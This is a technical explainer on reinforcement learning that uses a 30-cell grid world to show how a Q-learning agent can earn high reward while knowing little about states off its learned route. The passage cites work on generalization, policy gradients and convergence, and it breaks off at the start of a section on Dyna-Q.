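# Why high reward can hide missing knowledge in reinforcement-learning policies that visit few states

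## States, policies, returns and what it means for a policy to lack knowledge

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Each action leads to a new situation and sometimes to a reward, and over many repetitions the agent shifts towards the actions that brought reward. Engineers usually judge a trained agent by how much reward it collects.

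An agent can get a high score of this kind and still lack a good deal of knowledge. Once it finds a short, reliable path to reward, it tends to keep taking that path, so it gets little or no experience of other situations. This doesn't lower its score, which measures only what happens on the path. If the same agent starts somewhere else, it may do something useless. Describing exactly what it lacks requires some mostly standard terms and a distinction between bad estimates and bad actions, which are easy to confuse.

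### The standard model

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, defines it by five ingredients: a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, transition probabilities P, rewards R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. P_a(s, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R_a(s, s′) is the reward for that transition. A state is a complete description of the agent's situation, complete in the sense that the next state depends only on it and on the chosen action, whatever happened earlier. (Real agents often get less than this. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, starts from an agent that receives observations, and treats the case where an observation reveals the whole state as a simplification.)

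A policy, π, is a rule that maps states to actions. A deterministic policy gives one action per state, a = π(s), and a stochastic policy gives a probability for each action, π(a|s). Both kinds cover every state in S, including states the agent has never visited. The agent will therefore act in any state, and you can't tell from the action alone whether it has visited that state a thousand times or never.

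The return, G, is the cumulative reward of an episode (one run from a starting state to an ending state), with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the fifth step adds 0.9⁴, or about 0.656, to the return. An agent therefore gets a higher return by reaching the same reward sooner.

Two functions describe how much return to expect. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards, and the action value is the same thing with the first action fixed:

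V^π(s) = E[G | start in s, follow π]

Q^π(s, a) = E[G | start in s, take a, then follow π]

Murphy writes the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximises V^π(s₀), where s₀ is the initial state. V\*(s) and Q\*(s, a) stand for the highest values that any policy can achieve, and they satisfy a recursive equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q\*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)]

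Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The agent doesn't know Q\*, so it keeps estimates, written Q(s, a). From here on, "Q-value" means such an estimate. Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, moves Q(s, a) a little towards the right-hand side of that equation each time the agent tries action a in state s.

Given Q-values, the obvious way to act is greedily, by taking the action with the highest one:

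π(s) = argmax Q(s, a)

An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action it estimates to be best, but with probability ε, the exploration rate, it takes a random action. Plaat's illustration is a person who has just moved to a new neighbourhood and, after some trial and error, has memorised a route to the supermarket. Always walking that route is the greedy choice. The textbook reason to explore is that trying another street now and then, though it takes extra time, might reveal a shorter way. A resident who always walks the same route also learns nothing about the other streets, even though they get the groceries every week. That may not matter until they have to find their way from one of those streets.

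In a small problem, a table stores the Q-values, with one entry per state and action, and changing one entry doesn't affect the others. Most practical problems have far too many states for a table, so programmers use a neural network f_θ(s), whose vector of adjustable parameters θ is much shorter than the list of states. All states share these parameters, so learning in one state changes the estimates in others, which can make them more or less accurate. The network also produces estimates for states that never occurred in training.

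### A grid of thirty cells

A grid world with 5 rows and 6 columns illustrates these ideas. The notation (2, 6) means row 2, column 6. The agent starts at the top left, and the episode ends when it enters the goal at the top right.

| Row | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Col. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start → | → | → | → | → | goal |
| 2 | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 3 | · | · | · | · | · | · |
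| 4 | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 5 | · | · | · | · | · | · |

There are four moves: up, right, down and left. A move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it was. Entering the goal pays 1, everything else pays 0, and γ = 0.9. When the agent explores, it draws its random move from all four, the greedy one included, so at ε = 0.1 it takes the greedy move 92.5% of the time. (Plaat's version draws only from the other actions, which would make it 90%.)

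The grid has 29 non-terminal states (30 cells minus the goal) with four moves in each, so the table holds 116 Q-values. A cell d moves away from the goal has a best value of V\* = 0.9^(d−1), because the single reward arrives on move d. The start is five moves away, so its best return is 0.656. The bottom left corner is nine moves away and has a value of 0.430, the lowest in the grid.

The only shortest route runs straight along the top row. It passes through five non-terminal states and uses 20 of the 116 table entries (four moves in each state). An agent with this policy never visits the other 24 states or uses their 96 entries.

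### Route, off-route and unreachable states

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) turn this rough picture into a partition of the state space. They fix a small probability threshold, α, and sort states as follows.

- On-policy states are those the agent encounters with probability greater than α when it follows its learned policy from one of its starting states.
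- Off-policy states are those that some policy would encounter with probability greater than α from the same starting states, but the learned policy doesn't.
- Unreachable states are valid states that fall in neither group, because no policy gets there from the starting states with probability above α.

This report calls the three groups of states route, off-route and unreachable. It uses "off-route" instead of "off-policy" because "off-policy learning" already describes an algorithm that learns about one policy while acting on another. Q-learning, the standard example, updates its estimates using the value of the best next action, even when the agent explores and takes a different one. An agent can use Q-learning and still never visit an off-route state, for example if it only ever walks the top row.

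In the grid, the trained greedy policy has 5 route states and 24 off-route states. No state is unreachable, since the four moves let an agent get anywhere. Witty and colleagues illustrate their partition with a different grid, in which every move takes the agent one column to the right (straight, diagonally up or diagonally down). If the 5-by-6 grid had those moves, ten cells in its lower left would be unreachable from the start. These include the bottom left corner, although an agent placed there could still reach the goal in five moves. So an unreachable state can be a sensible place for an agent to be, but we can observe the agent there only if we intervene and put it there.

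The threshold α hardly matters for a greedy policy in a grid without randomness, because every state has a visit probability of 0 or 1. It matters more if the agent keeps exploring. At ε = 0.1, the agent steps down out of the start cell on 2.5% of first moves, so with α at 1% the cell below the start would count as on-policy. Here, "the route" means the route the greedy policy takes with exploration switched off.

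The partition also depends on where the finished policy goes, which may differ from where the agent went during training. Witty and colleagues chose this definition because an outside evaluator may have the environment but no record of the training episodes. They point out that an agent that stores its values in a table and explores enough could visit every off-policy state during training and learn correct values for all of them. Such an agent would still walk only the top row afterwards. Ignorance about an "off-route" state would therefore not affect the policy's score, but the policy isn't necessarily ignorant about that state.

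### No estimate, wrong estimate, wrong action

Witty and colleagues don't settle that question with a single number. For each of their three groups they set two conditions. The agent's estimate must lie within a small margin δ of the return its own policy actually earns, and that return must lie within a small margin β of the best achievable. For on-policy states this reads:

|V̂(s) − V^π(s)| < δ and V\*(s) − V^π(s) < β

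where V̂(s) is the agent's estimate, in a table the highest Q-value for the state. For off-policy and unreachable states they ask the same of every action's value. Meeting both conditions on the on-policy states is what they call repetition, the weakest of their standards, and they observe that a large body of work implicitly uses it as the measure of success.

A table can also fail in a more basic way, by having no estimate for an entry. An entry that has never been updated from experience still contains its initial number, typically 0. In this grid the smallest correct value of any entry is 0.9⁹, about 0.387 (for pushing against the wall in the bottom left corner, for example), so a 0 is always a placeholder and never a correct value of Q\*.

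These three failures (no estimate, a wrong estimate, a wrong action) often occur together, but one can occur without another. The table illustrates this with the cell directly below the goal, (2, 6), where the right move is up, which earns 1 immediately. It gives some possible contents of the cell's four entries and what follows from each.

| Q-values for up, right, down, left | Greedy move | Return earned from the cell | Highest Q-value minus that return | Best return minus that return |
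|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.81 (all correct) | up | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3, 0, 0, 0 | up | 1 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0.81 | left | 0.81 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, with ties going to up | up | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, with ties going to down | down | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that had entered the goal from this cell only once or twice might have an entry like 0.3. That estimate is badly off, but the agent still chooses the best action because greedy choice depends only on which entry is largest.

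In the case where the Q-value for left is 0.81, the agent has never tried going up. It has learned a three-move detour (left, up along column 5, then right into the goal), and its highest Q-value exactly matches the return from that detour. Comparing predicted with actual return would show no error, yet the agent earns 0.19 less than it would by going up, which would finish the episode in one move. The stricter form of the condition, which includes every action's value, does detect the problem, because the Q-value for up is 0 and its true value is 1.

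When a row is blank, its four entries are equal, so the program's tie-breaking rule determines the action. If the rule selects up, an agent with no knowledge of the cell behaves optimally in it. If the rule selects down, and the cells underneath are also blank, the agent walks to the bottom of the grid and pushes against the wall forever. Its estimate of 0 is then exactly right, because the policy fails completely and earns nothing.

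This can happen in more than one cell. Suppose training had filled in only the five route cells and left the other 24 blank. If the agent breaks ties by choosing up, it climbs to the top row from anywhere and then turns right, which is a shortest path from all 29 states. If it breaks ties by choosing down, it earns nothing when it starts from any of the 24 blank cells. The two agents have learned the same things, and both earn 0.656 from the usual start.

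So good behaviour in an off-route state is weak evidence of knowledge, at least when luck could have produced it. A wrong action by a greedy agent, however, does show that an estimate is wrong or missing somewhere, though perhaps in a different cell or for an action the agent never takes. This follows from the standard result that a policy that is greedy with respect to its own action values is optimal if those values are exactly right for every action in every state. A wrong or missing estimate doesn't always lead to a wrong action, as the 0.3 shows. Of the three failures, only the wrong action reduces reward, and only if the agent reaches the state where it would take it.

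The first failure is hard to detect in a neural network. A table can store a visit count beside each entry, and a count of zero shows that the entry's value is a placeholder. A network has no separate entry for each state, and it outputs four ordinary-looking values even for a state it has never visited, usually with one a little higher than the rest. We can't tell from those values alone whether the network learned them from experience in that state or whether they are a by-product of learning in other states.

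## Why the return does not depend on states the policy never visits

The agent that breaks ties by going up and the one that breaks them by going down earn the same return from the usual start. This follows from the definition of the return rather than from details of the grid, as we can see by writing the return as a sum over states instead of time steps.

### The return as a weighted sum

The weights in this sum come from the discounted state visitation distribution. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, define it for a policy π that starts in s₀ as

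d^π(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s)

where t runs over 0, 1, 2, … and Pr(s_t = s) is the probability that the agent is in s at step t. Roughly, d^π(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in s, with early steps counting for more. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. If r_π(s) is the expected immediate reward for acting by π in s, then

V^π(s₀) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ_s d^π(s) r_π(s)

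In the grid, the five route cells have weights of 0.1, 0.09, 0.081, 0.0729 and 0.0656, and the other 24 have a weight of zero. The goal has the remaining 0.59, because we treat the agent as staying there after the episode and receiving no further reward. Only the last move gives a reward, which is 1, so the return is 0.0656 × 1 / 0.1 = 0.656, as before.

Now take a state where d^π(s) = 0 and change the policy's choice there to anything at all. The reward term r_π(s) may change, but its weight is zero. One might still worry that the new choice changes the weights, since an action also affects where the agent goes next. To see that it can't, look at the equation that the weights satisfy:

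d^π(s′) = (1 − γ) 1[s′ = s₀] + γ Σ_s d^π(s) Σ_a π(a|s) P_a(s, s′)

Here 1[s′ = s₀] equals 1 for the start state and 0 for every other state. The equation always multiplies the policy's choice at s by d^π(s). If d^π(s) is zero, the old weights still solve the equation after that choice changes. For γ below 1 the equation has only one solution, so the weights stay the same. An agent has to reach a state before its choice there can affect where it goes next. The same argument holds if the choices at any number of unvisited states change at once.

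Evaluators often report the undiscounted sum of rewards, which also doesn't depend on states the policy never visits. For episodes of bounded length and rewards that depend only on the state, *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2020) writes the expected sum as the expected number of visits to each state times the reward there, added up over all states. A state the policy never visits has zero expected visits, so its term is zero.

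Each of the 24 unvisited cells offers four moves, so 4²⁴ deterministic policies (about 2.8 × 10¹⁴) share the top-row route and have exactly the same return. Twenty of the unvisited cells have two best moves, up and right, and the four below the goal have only one, so only 2²⁰ of these policies (about a million) take a shortest path from every cell. A policy drawn at random from the tied ones would have about a 1 in 268 million chance of doing so. More evaluation episodes from the usual start wouldn't help us find one that does, because all the tied policies have the same return from there.

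In supervised learning, engineers test a model on examples that they kept out of training. Witty and colleagues consider this separation misleading in reinforcement learning, because the policy so strongly influences which data the agent gathers. A test that begins from the usual starting point mostly samples the same states the agent visited in training.

The tie also affects training. Some algorithms, known as policy gradient methods, adjust the policy directly in whatever direction raises the return. If the adjustable parameters are the action probabilities themselves, Agarwal and colleagues give the slope as

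∂V^π/∂π(a|s) = 1/(1 − γ) × d^π(s) Q^π(s, a)

This is zero wherever d^π(s) is zero, however bad the policy's choice there may be.

### States the policy visits rarely

Real environments usually have some randomness, so many off-route states have a small probability of a visit instead of none. The return then depends on them, but only slightly. Suppose two policies agree everywhere outside a set of states B, and an episode enters B with probability p. The policies act identically up to the moment of entry, so p is the same for both, and so are the returns of the episodes that never enter B. Only a fraction p of the episodes can differ, and each by no more than the range of possible returns:

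|V^π(s₀) − V^π′(s₀)| ≤ p (G_max − G_min)

Suppose that in one episode out of a thousand, the agent's first move in the grid slips and the agent lands in the cell below the start. A policy that can reach the goal from there still gets a return of 0.531 in that episode, while a policy that walks down to the bottom wall gets 0. Their expected returns are 0.6560 and 0.6554, so failing completely in the rare states lowers the expected return by only about 0.0005.

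An evaluator who runs 100 test episodes probably wouldn't see even that. The chance that no episode includes a slip is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, and without a slip the two policies produce identical records. It takes about 3,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one slip.

By the statistical rule of three, if an event doesn't occur in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n. This comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p, which gives approximately −ln(0.05)/n, where −ln(0.05) is about 3. A hundred independent episodes without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, thirty times the rate in the example.

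Even this weak guarantee holds only if the test episodes are drawn independently from the conditions the agent will meet later. A greedy agent in a deterministic grid with one start cell repeats the same episode every time, so a thousand runs without a failure give no more evidence than one. The rule also bounds only how often failures occur under the tested conditions, not what happens if the agent starts somewhere it never went in the test.

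The product p × (G_max − G_min) isn't always small. If a crash takes 1,000 points off the return and happens once in a thousand episodes, it lowers the expected return by one point, and a designer who knew the expected return exactly would notice. But 100 test episodes would include no crash about 90% of the time, so the average from a small test can look fine even when the true expected return reflects the problem.

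Training can also make a state rare that wasn't rare at first. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two states, i and j. The initial policy spends 80% of its time in i and 20% in j. By following the gradient, the agent learns to stay in i more often, so it visits j less and learns less there. The average reward settles on an extremely flat plateau while the share of time in j falls as low as 10⁻⁷. The agent might still reach a good policy eventually, but it almost never visits j, which it must do to get a nonzero estimate of the gradient.

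### Where a better policy would go

Unvisited states can matter even if nothing outside the policy takes the agent to them, because a better route for the same task, from the same start, may run through them.

Kakade and Langford's performance difference lemma makes this precise. It uses the advantage of an action, A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), which is what the agent gains by taking a once in s and then returning to π, compared with following π from the outset. For any two policies π′ and π,

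V^π′(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ_s d^π′(s) Σ_a π′(a|s) A^π(s, a)

To prove this, we run π′ from s₀ and at each step compute the reward plus γV^π(s_{t+1}) minus V^π(s_t). The expected value of this difference is the advantage of the action π′ took. In the discounted sum of these differences, the intermediate V^π terms cancel, which leaves the return of π′ minus V^π(s₀).

This formula uses the advantages of the current policy π but weights them according to π′, the policy we compare with π. So whether π′ is better depends on the advantages in the states π′ would visit, and the current agent may never have visited them.

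In a variant of the grid, the bottom left corner also ends the episode and gives a reward of 5. The corner is four moves from the start, so walking straight down gives a return of 5 × 0.9³ = 3.645. Suppose the agent still follows the top row and would move up in every off-route cell. The table lists the advantage of moving down, relative to that policy, in each cell on the way to the corner.

| Cell | Advantage of moving down | Discount factor | Contribution |
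|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), start | −0.125 | 1 | −0.125 |
| (2, 1) | −0.112 | 0.9 | −0.101 |
| (3, 1) | −0.101 | 0.81 | −0.082 |
| (4, 1) | 4.522 | 0.729 | 3.296 |

The contributions add up to about 2.99, the difference between 3.645 and 0.656. The only positive contribution comes from (4, 1), a cell the agent never enters. No move on the top row has a positive advantage. An engineer could compute Q^π exactly for every move on the route and find nothing to improve, although the agent earns less than a fifth of what it could.

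For a small change to the policy, the improvement in return depends on the average advantage over the states the current policy visits, but the distance to the optimum depends on the average advantage over the states an optimal policy visits. Kakade and Langford call this a measure mismatch. They describe the return as "insensitive to policy improvement at unlikely states", even though improvement there may be necessary for near-optimal reward.

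How large can the hidden loss be? Suppose that no policy has an average advantage of more than ε, where the average runs over the states the current policy visits in training. Kakade and Langford prove that the current policy then falls short of an optimal policy π\* by at most

ε/(1 − γ) × max_s [d^π\*(s) / d_train(s)]

where d_train is the visitation distribution in training. The last factor is a distribution mismatch coefficient. It is the largest ratio, over all states, of the weight that an optimal policy gives a state to the weight that training gives it.

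In the original grid the top-row route is optimal, so the ratio is 1 in all five route cells and the bound is tight enough to be useful. In the variant, an optimal policy gives (4, 1) a weight of 0.0729, while training along the top row gives it zero, so the coefficient is infinite. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that the coefficient is finite exactly when the training distribution gives some weight to every state that has weight under the other distribution. Otherwise, even an arbitrarily small ε does not bound the loss, because the average that defines ε leaves out the states where the loss arises.

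Agarwal and colleagues use a version of the coefficient whose denominator is μ, the distribution of starting states in training. The corresponding bound is looser by another factor of 1/(1 − γ), but the coefficient no longer depends on which states the current policy visits. If training in the variant started equally often in each of its 28 non-terminal cells, the largest ratio would be 0.1 × 28 = 2.8, at the usual start cell. One episode in 14 would then begin next to the corner with reward 5, either in the cell above it or in the one to its right.

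A finite coefficient can still be useless in practice. Kakade and Langford describe a chain of states in which two of the three actions move the agent left and one moves it right, towards the goal. With 50 states, an agent that picks actions at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the goal. Training gives the states near the goal some weight, but too little for anyone to collect data there.

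Agarwal and colleagues prove that the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update, gets within ε of the optimum in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps, with no mismatch coefficient in the bound. The proof assumes exact gradients, so the rescaled update uses correct advantages even in states the agent hardly ever visits. When the algorithm has to fit the values with a restricted family of functions, the coefficient returns as a multiplier on the approximation error. This suggests that the obstacle is missing information about rarely visited states, since an algorithm with that information overcomes it.

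### The case for knowing only the route

If a task always begins in the same place, the agent needs to know only how to act in the states it will enter, so there is a good argument that its missing knowledge of other states is not a defect. Barto, Bradtke and Singh (1995), in *Learning to act using real-time dynamic programming*, built an algorithm around this idea. Such an agent needs an optimal partial policy, a rule that covers only the relevant states, meaning those that an optimal policy can reach from the start. In the original grid, these are the five route cells. In a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells with start and goal in opposite corners, a shortest route passes through 1,998 of the million cells, or 0.2%, and time spent learning the rest would be wasted.

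Real-time dynamic programming (RTDP) runs trials from the start state. In each state it enters, it uses a model of the environment to update that state's value from the values of the possible next states, then takes the action that looks best. Unlike older planning methods, it doesn't sweep through the whole state space. Barto and colleagues proved that it reaches optimal behaviour in several classes of problems, though *Solving Stochastic Shortest-Path Problems with RTDP* notes that it converges only asymptotically. That paper also treats many states as irrelevant when the start is fixed. The Encyclopedia of Machine Learning and Data Mining's *Real-Time Dynamic Programming* (2017) lists an accurate model as a requirement.

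An agent of this kind can establish that its route is optimal while knowing very little about the rest of the grid. Suppose every value estimate starts at 1, the highest value of any cell in the original grid. Updates can lower an estimate, but never below V\*. Once the estimates along the greedy route are consistent, the estimate for the start cell equals the return that the route earns. That estimate is also at least V\*, and no route can earn more than V\*, so the route is optimal.

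If ties go to the top row, this requires lowered estimates in only six off-route cells, all near the start, and even these estimates can be wrong. For example, the estimate for the cell below the start can stop at 0.729, although its correct value is 0.590. The other 18 cells can keep their initial estimate of 1 forever. The agent doesn't know their correct values, but it has a sound reason not to learn them for this task.

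The argument depends on the high initial estimates. In the variant with the 5 in the corner, an agent whose estimates start at zero might settle on the top row.

Partial knowledge can also be an advantage when an agent can't represent every policy. With a table, some policy is optimal from all states at once, so learning to act well in more states doesn't require giving up return. A small neural network may have no parameter setting that works well in every state. Kakade and Langford warn that, within a restricted class, the policy that does best on average over many starting states may do poorly from the start that matters. An engineer who insists on broad competence could therefore get a lower return on the actual task.

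So for a fixed task, missing knowledge about off-route states is harmless if the route really is optimal and nothing ever takes the agent off it. That second condition contains several assumptions:

- Every episode begins in one of the usual starting states.
- The dynamics and rewards stay as they were. If someone puts a wall in the fourth cell of the top row, the agent walks to the third and pushes against the wall forever. A detour through the second row would still earn 0.531.
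- Nobody interrupts. A person who takes control for a few steps and hands it back in the middle of the grid has in effect chosen a new starting state.

The argument still holds when the environment is random, but more states become relevant. If every move has a 1% chance of going in a random direction, the agent can end up in any of the 29 cells, and an optimal partial policy has to cover all of them. The agent would still visit most of those cells too rarely for it to learn much about them or for an ordinary test to show what it does there.

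Whether the assumptions hold depends on how people will use the agent, and a high return doesn't show whether they hold. They may be reasonable for a robot arm that works behind a fence and resets to the same position after every cycle, but they are much harder to defend for a delivery robot that pedestrians can pick up and turn around.

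## How Q-learning settles on a short route

An agent ends up on a narrow route because of how it learns. The 5-by-6 grid is small enough that we can follow the learning one update at a time.

After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, Q-learning changes one entry of the table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here η is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the entry moves. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target, and the difference in brackets is the temporal-difference error. If s′ ends the episode, no later reward can follow, so the target is just r.

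### Five passes along the top row

Suppose all 116 entries start at 0 and the learning rate is 1, so each update replaces the old entry with the target. This rate is reasonable here because a given move in this grid always has the same result. It would be unwise in a random environment, where the next target might be different.

At first, all four moves tie for the greedy choice in every cell. If the program breaks ties at random, the agent takes about 129 moves on average to get from the start to the goal, which is between four and five visits per cell. It may see more of the grid in this episode than in any later one, but it learns only from the last move. Until then the table holds only zeros, so each update replaces a 0 with 0.9 × 0.

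Suppose the agent enters the goal from the left in this first success and walks along the top row in every later episode. The table shows the Q-value for "right" in each cell of the route after each pass, counting the first success as pass 1.

| Pass | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 3) | (1, 4) | (1, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
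| 4 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.6561 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

On each pass the value moves back only one cell, because the agent updates each cell before the one after it. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a textbook chapter that trains agents on a small frozen lake, describes the same movement.

A sixth pass changes nothing, since the temporal-difference error is now zero for every move on the route. Five of the 116 entries are enough for the maximum return. The other 111 are still 0, including the 15 for moving up, down or left from the route cells.

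A real run would be messier because, until some value reaches the start cell, the agent wanders at the beginning of each episode and fills in a few off-route entries. It could also settle on a worse route. If the first trail of positive values to reach the start runs down one cell, along the second row and up into the goal, the start cell has a positive entry for "down" and a 0 for "right". An agent that doesn't explore will then take this seven-move detour in every episode and earn 0.531 instead of 0.656.

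The agent can settle on a route before its values are accurate. With a learning rate of 0.5, the start cell's entry for "right" is about 0.02 after five passes. That is 3% of its correct value, but it is already higher than the entries for the other three actions, which are still zero. Humphrys, a computer scientist, says that a Q-learning agent normally fixates on the best action long before the Q-values reach their final levels. With the detour, it would fixate on an inferior action just as early.

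### How values and data reinforce each other

Once "right" has the highest entry in the start cell, the agent's probability of taking it rises from 25% to 92.5% (at ε = 0.1) or to 100% (without exploration). Nearly all new data from that cell then come from moving right. Those data confirm the entry for "right" and don't change the others, so the agent keeps moving right. As Stanford CS221's *MDPs* points out, the agent's rule for collecting data has to produce information about every state and action.

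*Temporal-Difference Learning* describes how this loop corrects overestimates but not underestimates. Suppose the start cell's entry for "down" were 2, which is far too high. The agent would move down, find only zeros in the cell below, and lower the entry to 0. That is too low, because the correct value of moving down is 0.531. This error can last forever, because the low entry keeps the agent from moving down, which is the only way to discover the error.

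Checking the agent's estimates against its own experience won't reveal the problem either, because a table can satisfy the Bellman equation for every move the agent makes and still be badly wrong about the values of those moves. In the variant of the grid with a reward of 5 in the bottom left corner, the correct value of moving right from the start is 2.95, since the agent could still turn round and walk to the corner. The table has 0.6561, which is consistent with the next cell's highest entry because 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.6561. The maximum in the target also covers moves the agent has never tried, but their entries are still 0.

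Several ordinary design choices strengthen the loop.

Discounting makes the route short. With γ = 1 and a single reward at the goal, the correct value of all 116 entries would be 1, because no move makes the goal unreachable. An agent with a perfect table could then wander at random or push against a wall. A penalty for each step also favours short routes. If every move gives a reward of −1, with no other reward and no discounting, the top row is worth −5 and the seven-move detour −7.

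Step penalties change the effect of starting Q-values at zero. In the original grid, no value is below 0, so an untried move looks worse than any move that has led towards the goal. If every move gives a reward of -1, the correct values are all negative and an untried move looks better than it is, so even a greedy agent tries it. *Learning to Act* describes the general technique of setting initial values high so that unexplored areas look good. This can fail in a noisy environment where, according to *Exploration and Exploitation*, a good action can get a low Q-value by bad luck and never recover if the agent has no other reason to explore.

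With a fixed start, the agent returns to the same corner after every success. If episodes began in a random cell instead, about 34 of every 1,000 would start in each of the 29 cells, even if the policy's usual route covered only a few of them.

Finally, engineers often lower the exploration rate, ε, during training because exploration reduces reward. In *Temporal-Difference Learning*, ε falls from 1 to 0.05 over the first half of the episodes and then stays there. The lake in that chapter is slippery and has holes, and the best policy reaches the goal within 100 steps 73% of the time. That drops to about 54% if the policy acts at random on one step in twenty. But lowering ε also removes most of the data about states and actions off the learned route.

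### How fast experience thins out

At ε = 0.1, the agent takes any particular non-greedy move with probability 0.1 / 4 = 0.025. To go straight down n rows from a route cell, it has to choose "down" n times in a row. If "down" is not the greedy move in any of the cells on the way, the probability of doing so is 0.025ⁿ.

The table gives the expected number of such arrivals in 1,000 episodes, assuming one visit to the route cell per episode. The last column instead covers the case where every cell below the route is blank and the program breaks ties at random.

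| Rows below the route | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1, blank cells below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 0.00002 | 0.4 |

At ε = 0.1, each further row down divides the number of arrivals by 40, so the agent walks straight down four rows about once in 2.6 million episodes. Halving ε halves arrivals one row down but divides arrivals four rows down by 16.

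The true counts are higher than estimates based on the first two columns, mainly because of ties. In a blank cell all four moves are tied, so each has a probability of 0.25, ten times that of a non-greedy move. While the route cell is also blank, four moves down in a row have a probability of 1 in 256. Paths that include sideways moves add some more arrivals.

Ties matter less as the agent learns values for the cells beside the route. When it steps from (2, 3) back up to (1, 3), the entry for "up" in (2, 3) becomes 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, and "up" is the greedy move there from then on. The agent has learned a correct and useful move for an off-route cell, so it will go beyond that cell less often.

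In the variant, the corner with the reward of 5 is four rows below the start. If the agent has learned to go back up in each cell on the way, it would take about 2.6 million episodes to walk straight down into the corner once, and it would then learn only the entry for "down" in (4, 1). Carrying that value back to (3, 1) would take another unlikely walk, which happens about once in 64,000 episodes. The next two steps back would take about 1,600 and 40 episodes. Only then would the start cell have an entry that makes the agent prefer the better route.

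### What the convergence theorem requires

Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the table converges to Q\* with probability 1, which seems to contradict all this. The theorem assumes bounded rewards and learning rates that, for each state and action, add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. It also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan call this the most important condition and accept that it may seem strong, but they say that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one.

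Their proof uses an imaginary card game, which also explains what happens to moves the agent never tries. Each card records one step of the agent's experience: the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The cards are stacked in the order the steps happened, above a bottom card that holds the initial Q-values. To take an action, the player searches down from the top for a card with the current state and that action, then flips a biased coin that lands heads with probability equal to the card's learning rate. If it lands heads, the player uses the card; otherwise, the player discards it and keeps searching. A player who uses a card collects its reward, moves to its next state and continues with only the cards below. If the player reaches the bottom card, the game ends and the player receives the initial Q-value for that state and action.

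Watkins and Dayan prove that the agent's Q-values are exactly the optimal values of this game. In the grid, with a learning rate of 1, the player always uses the first matching card. After five passes, a player who begins at the start cell can move right using a card from the fifth pass, then one from the fourth, and so on until a card from the first pass takes the player to the goal, for a value of 0.6561. After only four passes, the player runs out of matching cards before reaching the goal. A move that the agent has never tried has no card, so it ends the game and gives a reward of 0. The agent has in effect learned an optimal policy for a world where every untried move is a dead end.

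As the agent gathers more cards for every move, this imaginary world becomes more like the real one. *Week 11*, a grid-world demonstration from the Technical University of Denmark, uses an ε-greedy agent to gather them. A constant ε of 0.1 satisfies the theorem's condition in our grid, because the agent has some chance of reaching each cell in every episode. But the theorem assumes endless training, so the condition holds even if the agent walks straight to the bottom row only once in every 2.6 million episodes.

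If ε falls too quickly, the condition fails even though ε never reaches zero. Suppose ε is 1/k in episode k, and the agent has learned to return to the route from the cells beside it. It then needs at least two exploratory moves in the same episode to get two rows below the route, and the probability of that falls roughly as 1/k². The sum of these probabilities over all episodes is finite, so the agent gets there only a finite number of times, however long it trains. The expected number of arrivals by walking straight down from one route cell is about 0.1 over an infinite training run.

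The lake experiments in *Temporal-Difference Learning* suggest how much this matters in a small random environment. In five runs of 4,000 episodes, the greedy policy was optimal every time. The highest Q-value in each cell was off by at most 0.021, but the largest error over all moves was 0.131, because the agent updates non-greedy moves mainly when it explores. About one run in eight ended with at least one suboptimal greedy move, though this usually made little difference to performance. In a rare worst case, the agent still preferred the wrong first move and reached the goal less than half the time, because it undervalued the better move and seldom tried it.

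These results are fairly good, but the lake has only 16 cells, and the ice often pushes the agent sideways, so it visits other cells even without exploring. The agent in our grid isn't pushed this way. The lake results also show that a learning rate can meet the theorem's conditions but work poorly. With a rate of 1/(1 + n) on the n-th visit, all five runs estimated the value of the best first move at less than 0.03 after 4,000 episodes, when the correct value was 0.180.

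### When the maze changes after training

A settled route can also become the wrong one. Two standard textbook experiments test this with Dyna-Q, an agent that adds planning to Q-learning. It stores the result of every move it has tried, and after each real move it uses some of the stored results to make extra updates. Without these planning steps, it is ordinary Q-learning.

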